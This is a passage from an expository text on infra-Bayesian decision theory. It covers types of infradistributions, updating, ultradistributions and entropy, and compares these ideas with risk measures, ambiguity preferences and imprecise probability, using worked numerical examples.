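The infradistribution's set is the line segment of distributions (p, (1 − p)/2, (1 − p)/2). If this segment is an average of A and B, then A and B both contain the point mass on state 1. Averaging that point mass with any other member of A or B must give a point of the segment, so A and B both lie on the same line. The segment includes every probability distribution on this line, so it contains both A and B. The segment's other end, (0, 0.5, 0.5), is an average of two points of the segment only if both are that end, so A and B both contain it and, being convex, equal the whole segment. The infradistribution isn't sharp, because Murphy can't put all the mass on state 2.

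### How the types fit together

Offsets are never negative and normalisation requires λ + b ≥ 1. If each minimal point is plotted with λ on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, all of them lie on or above the horizontal axis and on or above the diagonal from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Homogeneous infradistributions keep to the axis, cohomogeneous ones to the diagonal, and C-additive ones to the vertical line λ = 1. These three lines meet only at the corner (1, 0), which is the crisp case, so any two of the three laws imply the third:

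- If b = 0 and λ + b = 1, then λ = 1.
- If b = 0 and λ = 1, the infradistribution is crisp by definition.
- If λ + b = 1 and λ = 1, then b = 0.

A homogeneous infradistribution that is 1-Lipschitz is crisp. With b = 0, normalisation becomes λ ≥ 1 and the Lipschitz bound gives λ ≤ 1, so λ = 1.

Normalisation also requires H to contain one pair with b = 0 and one with λ + b = 1. In a 1-Lipschitz infradistribution, the pair with b = 0 must have λ = 1, by the same reasoning. In a homogeneous infradistribution, the pair with λ + b = 1 can be chosen to have b = 0, so it also has λ = 1. Every infradistribution in the table therefore contains at least one probability distribution with no offset, and the value of a bet under h is never above its expected value under that distribution. An infradistribution outside these types need not contain such a distribution.

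### Updating a crisp belief

The original three-state belief, made up of P = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), Q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and their mixtures, is crisp. After the agent learns that state 3 did not occur, the type of its belief depends on the off-event payoff g.

| g | From P | From Q | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | λ = 1, b = 0 | λ = 2, b = 0 | Homogeneous |
| 0.5 | λ = 2/3, b = 1/3 | λ = 4/3, b = 0 | None of the above |
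| 1 | λ = 1/2, b = 1/2 | λ = 1, b = 0 | Cohomogeneous |

The middle row shows that a general infradistribution can value a sure payoff at more than the agent would receive. A sure payoff of 0.5 is worth 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 = 2/3 under the pair from P and 4/3 × 0.5 = 2/3 under the pair from Q, so its worst-case value is 2/3. These values still rank bets correctly, but they are not guaranteed payoffs.

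Updating with g = 0 keeps a homogeneous belief homogeneous. The raw update adds nothing to the offsets, so they stay at 0, and normalisation only divides the measures by a constant. Updating with g = 1 keeps a cohomogeneous belief cohomogeneous. The raw update moves the mass outside the event into the offset, so λ + b is still 1. Normalisation then subtracts h(0) from this total and divides by 1 − h(0), which gives 1 again. Appel and Kosoy found that updating preserves almost no other convenient property.

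An update with g = 0 or g = 1 preserves crispness only if every distribution in the set gives the observation the same probability. With g = 0, for example, the new scale of each distribution is its probability for the observation divided by the lowest such probability in the set. These scales all equal 1 only if the probabilities are equal. If g varies from outcome to outcome, even equal probabilities may not preserve crispness. In the earlier example of COPY and REVERSE HEADS, the two environments gave heads the same probability but led to different offsets. After normalisation, both pairs have λ = 1, with offsets of 0.5 and 0, so the updated belief is C-additive but not crisp.

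If an agent starts with a set of probability distributions and wants its later choices to agree with its earlier plans, it needs more than sets of probability distributions. Appel and Kosoy give this as the reason for going beyond the existing theory of imprecise probability. If the agent doesn't care what happens outside the event, Appel favours g = 1 over g = 0, because he thinks it is clearly more sensible for the values to depend mainly on the distributions that made the observation most likely.

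### Constants and discount factors

C-additivity ensures that an agent's past earnings don't affect its choice between future bets. If it has earned r and its future payoff is f, its total is worth h(r + f) = r + h(f). Appel and Kosoy also rely on C-additivity when they combine beliefs about different quantities into products.

Many learning problems also discount future rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. If the agent receives r now and V is the payoff from the next step onwards, a crisp belief gives

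h(r + γV) = r + γ·h(V)

so the agent can evaluate the future separately and then discount the result. A C-additive belief only gives r + h(γV), with γ still inside the functional.

Discounting can reverse an agent's preferences when its belief isn't crisp, as with the functional −ln E[exp(−f)] for a fair coin. A bet that pays 1 on tails is worth about 0.380, so the agent prefers a sure 0.4. If both payoffs are one step away and the discount factor γ is 0.5, the sure payoff is worth 0.2. The discounted bet pays 0.5 on tails and is worth −ln(0.5 + 0.5·exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.219, so the agent now prefers the bet. If it evaluates the payoffs without the discount at the next step, it will prefer the sure payoff again. Under a crisp belief, discounting multiplies both values by 0.5 and can't reverse the preference.

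### Ultradistributions

Appel and Kosoy also define ultradistributions, the optimistic counterpart of infradistributions. An ultradistribution assigns each payoff function f the largest value of m(f) + b over a set of pairs (m, b), with b ≤ 0 instead of b ≥ 0. Lowering b never raises the maximum, so lower completion replaces upper completion, and maximal points replace minimal ones. The functional is convex instead of concave, and the other four properties in the functional definition stay the same. When they introduced the idea, they had no particular use for it and didn't develop the theory in detail.

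One way to turn pessimism into optimism is to reverse the sign of the payoffs, evaluate them and reverse the sign again:

−h(−f) = −inf of [−m(f) + b] = sup of [m(f) − b]

For a crisp h, all the offsets are 0, so −h(−f) is the largest expected value of f over the same set of probability distributions. For the heads bet on the coin from the first section, h(f) = 0.2 and −h(−f) = 0.6, the gambler's buying and selling prices.

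If h isn't crisp, the guaranteed payoff b is subtracted instead of added. For example, −ln E[exp(−f)] becomes ln E[exp(f)], which is the maximum, over distributions q, of q(f) minus the divergence of q from the fair coin. A bet that pays 1 on tails is then worth about 0.620, compared with 0.380 under the pessimistic functional −ln E[exp(−f)].

The result may also fail to be normalised. An ultradistribution must give the constant 1 the value 1, but for the three-state belief after the update with g = 0, −h(−1) = 2. This can't happen if h is 1-Lipschitz, because then λ − b is never above 1, and it equals 1 for the probability distribution that H must contain.

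### Losses and ultracontributions

A different reversal suits cohomogeneous infradistributions better. Suppose that an agent measures its results as losses, where a loss of f means a payoff of 1 − f. Its worst-case expected loss is then 1 − h(1 − f). Since λ + b = 1 at every minimal point,

1 − h(1 − f) = 1 − inf of [λ − m(f) + b] = 1 − inf of [1 − m(f)] = sup of m(f)

where each m has total mass λ = 1 − b, which is at most 1. The offsets have disappeared. Receiving a payoff of 1 without playing is the same as having no loss, so the missing mass 1 − λ contributes nothing. After the update with g = 1, for instance, the bet on state 1 has a loss of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The measures (0.125, 0.375) and (0.75, 0.25) give it expected losses of 0.375 and 0.25. The worst case is 0.375, which is 1 minus the earlier value of 0.625.

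Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), a theory of agents that reason about themselves as part of the physical universe, uses this form throughout. It defines a contribution on a finite set as a measure with total mass at most 1. A homogeneous ultracontribution is a non-empty closed convex set of contributions that is also downward closed, meaning that reducing a member's mass at any outcome gives another member. The ultracontribution assigns a function f the largest value of m(f) over all contributions m in the set. A homogeneous ultradistribution is a homogeneous ultracontribution that contains at least one probability distribution.

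This agrees with the formula for 1 − h(1 − f), including the normalisation. The offset of a contribution is b = 1 − λ, so the smallest offset is 0 exactly when some member has mass 1. The condition λ + b = 1 gives h(1) = 1. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* notes that homogeneous ultradistributions are equivalent to cohomogeneous infradistributions, and that Appel wrote most of the proofs in terms of infradistributions before converting them.

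The agreement depends on the range of payoffs. Downward closure adds the zero measure to every set, so the worst-case expected loss can't be negative. For a loss of −1 in both states (a payoff of 2), the belief updated with g = 1 gives a worst-case loss of −0.5, but the downward-closed set gives 0. If losses are never negative, reducing the mass can't raise the expected loss, so the added measures make no difference. The paper's list of equivalent concepts takes f between 0 and 1, where the two forms agree.

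Updating is also simpler in terms of losses. With g = 1, the loss outside the observed event is 0, so the agent only has to delete the mass there and divide by the largest total that remains, without calculating offsets. Deleting the mass turns P and Q into (0.1, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2), with totals of 0.4 and 0.8. Dividing both by 0.8 gives (0.125, 0.375) and (0.75, 0.25). Before the division, the set is an ultracontribution but not an ultradistribution, because none of its members has mass 1.

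### Entropy

The Shannon entropy of a probability distribution μ on a finite set is

H(μ) = −(sum over x of μ(x)·ln μ(x))

measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is the shortest possible expected length of a message reporting the outcome, ignoring the need to round lengths to whole symbols. A code designed for a distribution q uses a message of length −ln q(x) for outcome x. If the true distribution is μ, the expected length is the cross-entropy H(μ, q) = −(sum over x of μ(x)·ln q(x)), which is smallest when q = μ.

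For a crisp infradistribution, the sender chooses q before Murphy chooses μ from the set. Cross-entropy is linear in μ and convex in q, so by the minimax theorem the sender's lowest worst-case cross-entropy is the same as if Murphy had chosen first. The entropy of a crisp infradistribution is therefore the largest entropy of any distribution in its set.

For a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the largest entropy is at 0.4:

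−0.4·ln 0.4 − 0.6·ln 0.6 ≈ 0.673 nats

A code designed for a bias of 0.4 has an expected length of 0.673 if the bias is 0.4 and 0.592 if it is 0.2. A code designed for 0.3, the middle of the interval, has a larger worst-case expected length, 0.696, which occurs if the bias is 0.4.

To extend the definition to all infradistributions, Appel and Kosoy start from Rényi entropy, a family of measures indexed by a number α. For α > 1, they define

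H_α(h) = α/(1 − α) · ln( sup over q of h(q^((α − 1)/α)) )

where q ranges over probability distributions and the exponent applies to each probability separately. If h is the expectation under a single distribution μ, Hölder's inequality shows that the supremum is (sum of μ(x)^α)^(1/α), which gives the usual Rényi entropy, ln(sum of μ(x)^α)/(1 − α).

Shannon entropy is the limit as α approaches 1. The exponent (α − 1)/α then approaches 0, so wherever q is positive the payoff function approaches the constant 1, and only the slopes of h at that constant affect the limit. The pairs that determine these slopes are those whose flat surfaces touch the graph of h at the constant 1, which are the pairs with λ + b = 1. Writing the measure of each such pair as λμ gives

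H(h) = largest λ·H(μ) over minimal points with λ + b = 1

The entropy calculation excludes every minimal point with λ + b above 1. In the three-state belief after the update with g = 0, only (0.25, 0.75) counts, and the entropy is about 0.562 nats. Replacing the other measure, (1.5, 0.5), with (1, 1) would raise the value of the bet on state 2 from 0.5 to 0.75 but leave the entropy unchanged. After the update with g = 1, all the minimal points count, and (0.75, 0.25) gives the largest value of λ·H(μ), again 0.562. Appel suspected that entropy was relevant only for cohomogeneous infradistributions, including crisp ones, and that applying it more widely stretched the definition too far.

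He later defined a Kullback–Leibler divergence between crisp infradistributions. For sets A and B, it is

D(A‖B) = max over q in B of min over p in A of D(p‖q)

where D(p‖q) is the ordinary divergence of p from q. It is 0 exactly when A contains B, so unlike the ordinary divergence it can be 0 for two different beliefs. If B contains only the uniform distribution on n outcomes, D(A‖B) equals ln n minus the entropy of A. For the coin with a bias between 0.2 and 0.4, this is 0.693 − 0.673 = 0.020. Appel describes the divergence as concave, but the inequality he derives says that the divergence between two mixtures is at most the mixture of the divergences. That is convexity, as for the ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence.

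## Counterparts in finance, economics and statistics

The use of worst-case expectations long predates infra-Bayesianism. Statisticians treat them as betting prices, economists use them to describe choice under ambiguity, and financial mathematicians use them to set capital reserves. Appel and Kosoy reached the idea independently and only later learned of the work on imprecise probability and nonlinear expectations. Several of their types of infradistribution have counterparts in this literature, though signs and technical conditions differ.

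| Type | Finance | Economics | Statistics and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Coherent risk measures | Maxmin expected utility | Coherent lower previsions, sublinear expectations |
| C-additive | Convex risk measures | Variational preferences | Centered convex previsions |
| 1-Lipschitz | Cash-subadditive risk measures | – | – |
| Homogeneous | – | Confidence functions | – |

### Sign conventions

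Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* calls h(f) a lower prevision and treats it as the highest price an agent would pay for the bet f. The corresponding upper prevision, −h(−f), is the lowest price at which the agent would sell f. Shige Peng's sublinear expectations are also upper expectations, since they give the largest expected value over a set of probability distributions. A risk measure ρ gives the smallest amount of cash that must be added to a position f to make it acceptable, so ρ(f) = −h(f). *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, by Pelessoni and Vicig, therefore interprets the risk of a position as the upper prevision of its negative.

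For the coin with a bias between 0.2 and 0.6, the heads bet has a lower prevision of 0.2 and an upper prevision of 0.6. Its risk is −0.2, so the holder could withdraw 0.2 and still have an acceptable position. A seller of the bet holds (−1, 0), which has a risk of 0.6, and must set aside that amount. Upper previsions and risk measures are convex, whereas h is concave, and risk falls as payoffs rise.

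### Four routes to the crisp case

Walley starts from bets. Suppose an agent names a buying price P(X) for each of several bets X. The prices are coherent if, for any finite choice of bets and any stakes sᵢ ≥ 0,

sup [ s₁(X₁ − P(X₁)) + … + sₙ(Xₙ − P(Xₙ)) − s₀(X₀ − P(X₀)) ] ≥ 0

where the supremum runs over the outcomes. The positive terms are the agent's gains from buying bets at its own prices, and the last term is a single bet in the opposite direction. For example, suppose the agent would pay 0.2 for the heads bet but only 1.1 for a bet X₀ that pays 2 on heads and 1 on tails. X₀ is the heads bet plus a sure 1, so the agent's first price implies that X₀ is worth at least 1.2. With both stakes equal to 1, the expression in brackets is −0.1 whatever the coin does, so the prices are not coherent. By Walley's lower envelope theorem, prices are coherent exactly when they are the worst-case values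 over some set of linear expectations.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the same kind of functional in 1989 from axioms about preferences. In their model, maxmin expected utility, an agent ranks acts by the lowest expected utility over a set of priors. One axiom, certainty independence, requires that mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportions, never changes their ranking. This corresponds to the crisp law h(c + af) = c + a·h(f). Another axiom, which corresponds to concavity, requires that an agent indifferent between two acts like a mixture of them at least as much. The payoffs f are utilities, so the agent may also be averse to ordinary risk in money.

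In finance, Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath introduced coherent risk measures in the late 1990s. *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity* (El Karoui and Ravanelli, 2007) defines them by monotonicity, convexity, cash additivity (ρ(f + c) = ρ(f) − c) and positive homogeneity (ρ(af) = a·ρ(f) for a ≥ 0). Substituting ρ = −h turns these conditions into monotonicity, concavity and the crisp law. Substituting −h(−f) for Peng's sublinear expectation likewise turns his axioms into the crisp conditions. Appel and Kosoy themselves identify crisp infradistributions with the functionals of Walley and Peng.

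### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is a coherent risk measure. At level α, it averages the payoff h over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In finance the sign of this average is usually reversed, but the version below keeps the sign of h.

Suppose the payoffs 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely. At level α = 0.5, the worst half of the outcomes is 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. This average is also the worst-case expected payoff when Murphy can replace the original distribution p with any q whose density relative to p is at most 1/α. Here the density is at most 2, so q can give each outcome a probability of at most 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Murphy minimizes the expected payoff by putting probability 0.5 on each of the payoffs 0 and 1, which again gives 0.5.

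| Level α | Largest probability for one outcome | Murphy's choice for payoffs 0, 1, 2, 3 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.417 | (0.417, 0.417, 0.167, 0) | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

At level 0.6, the worst 60% of outcomes includes only part of the probability of the outcome that pays 2, so Murphy's distribution gives that outcome a correspondingly smaller probability. The limit on density defines a closed convex set of distributions. If p has mass at most ε outside a compact region, every q in the set has mass at most ε/α outside it, so projected compactness holds and expected shortfall is a crisp infradistribution on any Polish space.

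Value at risk, which Pelessoni and Vicig describe as probably the most widespread risk measure, doesn't correspond to an infradistribution. Up to sign, it is a quantile. Let v(f) be the largest number x such that the payoff f falls below x with probability at most 0.3. On four equally likely states, the payoffs (0, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 1) each fall below 1 with probability 0.25, so both have value 1. A position holding half of each pays (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1), which falls below 1 with probability 0.5, so its value is 0.5. The expectation functional of an infradistribution must be concave, which would require a value of at least 1. Expected shortfall at level 0.3 values each original position at about 0.17 and the mixture at 0.5, so diversification raises the value in this example instead of lowering it.

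### Offsets as penalties

In 2002, Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied, and Marco Frittelli and Emanuela Rosazza Gianin, generalised coherent risk measures by dropping positive homogeneity. The resulting convex risk measures have the form

ρ(f) = sup over q of [q(−f) − α(q)]

where α(q) is a penalty for using the distribution q. Reversing the sign gives

h(f) = inf over q of [q(f) + α(q)]

so the penalty is an offset. El Karoui and Ravanelli give the smallest possible penalty as the supremum of q(−f) − ρ(f) over all payoffs f. Since ρ = −h, this is the supremum of h(f) − q(f), which is the smallest offset β(q) from the duality theorem. For C-additive functionals, then, financial mathematicians already had both maps between h and its representing set. A standard example is the entropic risk measure.

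In economics, the variational preferences that Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced in 2006 have the same form. The agent maximises the minimum over q of q(f) + c(q), where f again stands for utilities and c(q) is larger the less seriously the agent takes q. The axioms weaken certainty independence so that preferences may change with the size of the stakes but not when the same constant is added to every payoff.

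Pelessoni and Vicig came even closer to Appel and Kosoy's notation. Their centered convex previsions, which date from the early 2000s, are monotone, concave and translation-invariant functionals that give the constant 0 the value 0. They represent such a functional P by the set of all pairs (Q, r) with

Q(X) + r ≥ P(X) for every bet X

where Q is a linear expectation that gives the constant 1 the value 1, and r is a number. This is the set of a-measures that the duality theorem assigns to h, restricted to λ = 1 and without the compactness condition.

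Their theory also covers an agent that has priced only a few bets. Suppose it would pay 0.2 for the heads bet, 0.4 for the tails bet and 0 for nothing. Under Walley's natural extension, which derives the lowest coherent price from the existing ones, it should pay at least 5 × 0.2 = 1 for five copies of the heads bet. The convex natural extension allows only combinations of bets whose stakes add up to 1, and gives 0.2. Murphy can choose the pair that combines certainty of tails with an offset of 0.2. This pair gives the heads bet a value of 0.2 and the tails bet 1.2, which is consistent with the stated prices, but it gives five heads bets only 0.2. Pelessoni and Vicig mention liquidity as a reason to allow a lower price per copy for larger amounts, since an investor who has to sell a large holding at once may get less per unit than the current price.

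Offsets can also arise when someone pools expert opinions. In another of Pelessoni and Vicig's examples, an assessor reduces each expert's valuation by an amount that reflects distrust of that expert, and then takes the lowest result. Suppose two experts put the chance of heads at 0.5 and 0.3, and the assessor subtracts 0.1 and 0.2. A bet that pays nothing is then worth −0.2, which is unreasonable. Adding 0.2 to every value fixes this and leaves the experts with offsets of 0.1 and 0:

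h(f) = min(0.5f(H) + 0.5f(T) + 0.1, 0.3f(H) + 0.7f(T))

But the expert the assessor trusted less now has the smaller offset, and so more influence on the worst case. In an infradistribution, a less trusted distribution must have a larger offset.

### Total mass below 1

El Karoui and Ravanelli objected to cash additivity because a firm sets aside reserves today for a position that pays later. An extra dollar at the later date may reduce today's reserve by less than a dollar. They therefore require only

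ρ(f + c) ≥ ρ(f) − c for c ≥ 0

which becomes h(f + c) ≤ h(f) + c. For a monotone functional, this is equivalent to having a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If f′ exceeds f by at most d, then h(f′) ≤ h(f + d) ≤ h(f) + d, and the same argument applies with f and f′ exchanged. The converse is immediate. They also prove that these risk measures have a dual representation by measures with total mass at most 1 and a penalty for each, which are the scale and offset of an a-measure with λ ≤ 1.

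Not every cash-subadditive risk measure corresponds to a 1-Lipschitz infradistribution, because the risk measures are normalised only by h(0) = 0, while infradistributions also require h(1) = 1. Suppose a regulator thinks that the discount factor lies between 0.9 and 0.95. In the worst case, the low factor applies to gains and the high one to losses, so a sure gain of 1 is worth 0.9 today and a sure loss of 1 is worth −0.95. Dividing by h(1) = 0.9 gives an infradistribution, but a sure loss of 1 then has the value −0.95/0.9 ≈ −1.056, so the Lipschitz constant is above 1. A 1-Lipschitz infradistribution therefore corresponds to a cash-subadditive risk measure that doesn't discount a sure gain of 1.

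In other cases, normalisation is impossible. One of El Karoui and Ravanelli's examples, from Robert Jarrow, measures a firm's insolvency risk by the price of a put option, in effect insurance against the firm's value falling below zero. With gross interest rate r, the corresponding functional is h(f) = E[min(f, 0)]/r. It is 0 for every non-negative payoff, so h(1) = h(0) and the normalisation formula divides by zero.

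El Karoui and Ravanelli obtain their dual representation by adding an outcome in which the other party to the contract defaults. If the position then pays x, its value is

ĥ(f, x) = x + h(f − x)

This functional is cash-additive, and setting x = 0 recovers h. In the corresponding set of a-measures, the default outcome receives the missing mass 1 − λ. For example, the a-measure ((0.1, 0.4), 0.6) becomes the probability distribution (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) with the same offset of 0.6.

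The same construction explains cohomogeneous infradistributions, whose offset equals the missing mass. If the added outcome has value 1 instead of 0, no separate offset is needed. The three-state belief after the update with g = 1 becomes the crisp belief with corner points (0.125, 0.375, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25, 0). Appel and Kosoy call the added outcome "Nirvana".

### Total mass above 1

Homogeneous infradistributions resemble a 2009 model by Alain Chateauneuf and José Heleno Faro, in which a function φ assigns each distribution q a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. The agent values non-negative utilities f at the minimum of q(f)/φ(q) over distributions whose confidence is at least some positive threshold. Dividing by a low confidence raises the value under q, which makes q less useful to Murphy. The scale λ is 1/φ(q). Some distribution has confidence 1, which gives h(1) = 1, and the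 threshold puts an upper limit on λ.

This interpretation fails for negative payoffs. In the three-state belief after the update with g = 0, the scales are 1 and 2, so the agent has confidence 1 in the distribution from P and 0.5 in the one from Q. A sure payoff of −1 is worth −1 under the distribution from P and −2 under the one from Q, so the distribution in which the agent has less confidence determines the worst case. Chateauneuf and Faro avoid the problem by measuring utility upwards from the worst consequence, so it is never negative. Infradistributions on all bounded payoffs don't have that restriction.

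This update also has the strange effect of leaving the agent with half as much confidence in Q as in P, even though Q assigned the observation probability 0.8 and P assigned it only 0.4. This supports Appel's preference for g = 1.

### Guarantees of varying strength

The guarantee of a crisp infradistribution applies only if the true distribution lies in the set. Kosoy suggests that the guarantee of a non-crisp infradistribution varies with the true distribution, so one can regard the infradistribution as a fuzzy set of distributions. For three of the types, the bounds follow directly from m(f) + b ≥ h(f). Let q be the true distribution, and suppose H contains λq with the smallest possible offset b.

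| Type | What holds if q is true |
|---|---|
| C-additive | q(f) ≥ h(f) − b |
| Homogeneous | q(f) ≥ h(f)/λ |
| Cohomogeneous, λ > 0 | 1 − q(f) ≤ (1 − h(f))/λ |

For the entropic risk measure of a fair coin, the offset for a 0.6 chance of heads is about 0.020, so the guarantee for every bet falls by at most 0.020 if that is the true chance. In Chateauneuf and Faro's model, confidence is the fraction of the guaranteed utility that remains if q is the true distribution. For cohomogeneous infradistributions, the scale limits how much the expected loss can exceed its guaranteed level.

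### Values that cannot be prices

A general infradistribution can violate even Walley's weaker requirement of avoiding sure loss. Under this requirement, an agent that buys bets at its own prices, in any non-negative amounts, must not be certain to lose more than some fixed positive amount. Prices meet the requirement exactly when some linear expectation assigns every bet a value at least as high as its price. An infradistribution therefore meets it exactly when H contains a probability distribution with no offset, as it does for all the types in the table at the start of the previous section.

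The three-state belief after the update with g = 0.5 assigns the value 2/3 to a sure payoff of 0.5. An agent that used these values as prices would pay 2/3 for that payoff and certainly lose 1/6. Pelessoni and Vicig's centered convex previsions always lie between the lowest and highest possible payoffs, so they can't lead to this kind of loss.

### Continuity and compactness

The names of continuity conditions change with the sign convention. For a risk measure, continuity from above concerns payoffs that decrease to a limit, and continuity from below concerns payoffs that increase to a limit. Continuity from above is usually called the Fatou property, although El Karoui and Ravanelli use that name for continuity from below. For convex risk measures, continuity from below is equivalent to the Lebesgue property, which requires the risks of a bounded convergent sequence of payoffs to converge.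 Peng's continuity from above requires the sublinear expectation of fₙ to approach 0 whenever fₙ decreases to 0. In terms of h, the payoffs −fₙ increase to 0, so for continuous payoffs Peng's condition matches continuity from below for a risk measure.

Compact almost-support implies both kinds of continuity. Four functionals on the whole numbers illustrate how the conditions differ. The entropic and expected shortfall functionals in the table use the distribution that assigns probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ to each whole number n.

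| Functional | Respects decreasing limits | Respects increasing limits | Compact almost-support |
|---|---|---|---|
| lim inf of f(n) | No | No | No |
| inf of f(n) | Yes | No | No |
| −ln E[exp(−f)] | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expected shortfall | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For crisp functionals on the whole numbers, compact almost-support is equivalent to Peng's condition. If fₙ is 1 above n and 0 elsewhere, its sublinear expectation is the largest mass that any distribution in the set puts above n. This mass approaches 0 as n grows exactly when the set satisfies projected compactness.

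For C-additive functionals, respecting increasing limits is a weaker condition. If h respects increasing limits, the value vₙ it assigns to the payoff that is 0 up to n and −t above it approaches 0 as n grows. Every distribution q with offset at most c satisfies −t·q(above n) + c ≥ vₙ, so its mass above n is at most (c − vₙ)/t. Choosing first a large t and then a large n makes this bound as small as we like for all these q at once. The distributions with offset at most c therefore form a compact set after closure, even if all the distributions in H together do not. Appel's later weakening of compact almost-support uses the same idea. The result also resembles a 2006 theorem by Elyès Jouini, Walter Schachermayer and Nizar Touzi, which characterises the Lebesgue property by the compactness of the sets of distributions with bounded penalties.

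The Lebesgue property usually refers to payoffs on a space with a fixed reference probability, so changing a payoff on an event of probability 0 makes no difference. Infradistributions have no reference probability. For example, the sharp infradistribution h(f) = min f on [0, 1] includes a point mass at every number in the interval, and no single probability distribution gives positive mass to all of them. Peng's framework also allows sets of this kind.

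Whether a belief meets the condition also depends on which payoffs are allowed. If continuous payoffs on [0, 1] increase to 1 at every point, they do so uniformly, so their minimum approaches 1. This can fail for measurable payoffs. For example, bets that pay 0 when 0 < x < 1/n and 1 otherwise also increase to 1 at every point as n grows, but their minimum stays at 0, so the same belief meets the condition for continuous payoffs and fails it for measurable ones.

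The theories of Walley and of Pelessoni and Vicig allow every bounded payoff and use expectations that may be only finitely additive. The set of all such expectations is automatically compact, so these theories can represent complete ignorance about the value of a whole number. The compact almost-support condition on infradistributions excludes this case.

### Conditioning with offsets

Pelessoni and Vicig ended their paper by asking whether convex previsions could be extended to conditional bets. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015) covers such an extension. If every distribution P in the set gives the event B positive probability, a conditional convex prevision can take the form

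inf over P of [P(X|B) + α(P)/P(B)]

so it carries offsets through conditioning, as the infra-Bayesian update does. The formula is what one gets by performing the raw update with g = 0 and then dividing each a-measure by its own remaining mass P(B). The infra-Bayesian update divides all of them by the same constant.

The two give different results for the three-state belief when Q has an offset of 0.1. After the agent learns that state 3 did not occur, the conditional prevision consists of (0.25, 0.75) with offset 0 and (0.75, 0.25) with offset 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The infra-Bayesian update with g = 0 gives (0.25, 0.75) with offset 0 and (1.5, 0.5) with offset 0.25.

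| Payoffs in states 1 and 2 (0 in state 3) | Value before the observation | Conditional convex prevision | Infra-Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the observation, the agent prefers the bet on state 2 to receiving 0.5 in both state 1 and state 2. The agent keeps this preference under the infra-Bayesian update but reverses it under the conditional prevision.

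The conditional prevision's value of 0.375 is the highest price the agent would agree in advance to pay for the bet on state 2 if the deal is cancelled when state 3 occurs. At this price, the deal's expected value under Q is 0.6 × (−0.375) + 0.2 × 0.625 = −0.1, which the offset of 0.1 exactly cancels. Its expected value under P is positive. Separate normalisation also keeps every scale at 1, so the result remains a convex prevision. The infra-Bayesian update gives up this property to preserve the ranking of plans.

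### How much was new

Appel and Kosoy wrote in August 2020 that they had not found two of their innovations elsewhere. The first was to attach extra data to sets of probability distributions so that an agent's choices after updating agree with its earlier plans. They said they added this data because they could find no good update rule for a set of environments. The second was to connect the theory to environments and reinforcement learning.

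Earlier work had already gone beyond the crisp case by using offsets and masses other than 1. Convex risk measures had offsets in 2002, and Pelessoni and Vicig used sets of pairs within Walley's theory of imprecise probability. El Karoui and Ravanelli combined offsets with masses below 1, and Chateauneuf and Faro's model amounts to using masses above 1. Economists had also studied a class of functionals that includes those of all infradistributions. The uncertainty averse preferences that Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Luigi Montrucchio described in 2011 require monotonicity and quasiconcavity, which is weaker than concavity.

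The infra-Bayesian update rule also had a precedent. Kosoy later acknowledged that it is equivalent to Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 rule, which fixes the payoff outside the event. Gilboa and Schmeidler expressed their rule as a change in preferences, without a-measures or a dual functional. Appel and Kosoy's contribution was to turn it into a calculation on a-measures. None of the four types in the table at the start of this section is closed under updating with an arbitrary g, but the general class of infradistributions is, provided that normalisation succeeds. This is a reason to let λ and b vary together that had not arisen in finance or economics.

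Kosoy now regards combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning as the main novelty, though even this has antecedents. In 2005, Garud Iyengar published worst-case methods for Markov decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities, as did Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. Financial mathematicians also build risk measures in stages. El Karoui and Ravanelli show that some cash-subadditive measures result from applying an ordinary risk measure to the output of a conditional one, much as one might chain two infrakernels. Kosoy also cites a 2020 paper on zero-sum games by Tian and colleagues, whose result one can read as a regret bound for infra-Bayesian decision processes. The more distinctive aim of infra-Bayesianism is to learn which of many partial descriptions of the world hold when no hypothesis describes the environment completely.

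It is still uncertain how much of the general theory this aim requires. Kosoy has said that a good learning algorithm seems more important in practice than a good update rule, and that her early results on learning point towards affine infradistributions, a narrower class than the crisp ones. Infra-Bayesian physicalism seems to work better with cohomogeneous infradistributions. The 2026 program by Aryal and colleagues, however, uses general a-measures because it updates after each observation.

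## Mixing, uniting, intersecting and transporting infradistributions

Agents often have to build one belief from others, for example by weighting hypotheses in a prior or by combining two sources of information. Appel and Kosoy usually define such an operation first on functionals, where its counterpart in ordinary probability is easiest to recognise. They then guess the corresponding operation on sets of a-measures. The guess is right if the resulting set gives every payoff function the same worst-case value as the new functional. The set may still need to be closed, made convex or upper-completed, but these steps don't change any worst-case value.

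Suppose one belief puts a coin's chance of heads between 0.2 and 0.6, and another puts it between 0.4 and 0.9. There are three basic ways to combine them.

| Belief | Chance of heads | Value of the heads bet | Value of the tails bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| h₂ | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Equal mixture | 0.3 to 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Union | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Intersection | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

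### Mixtures and priors

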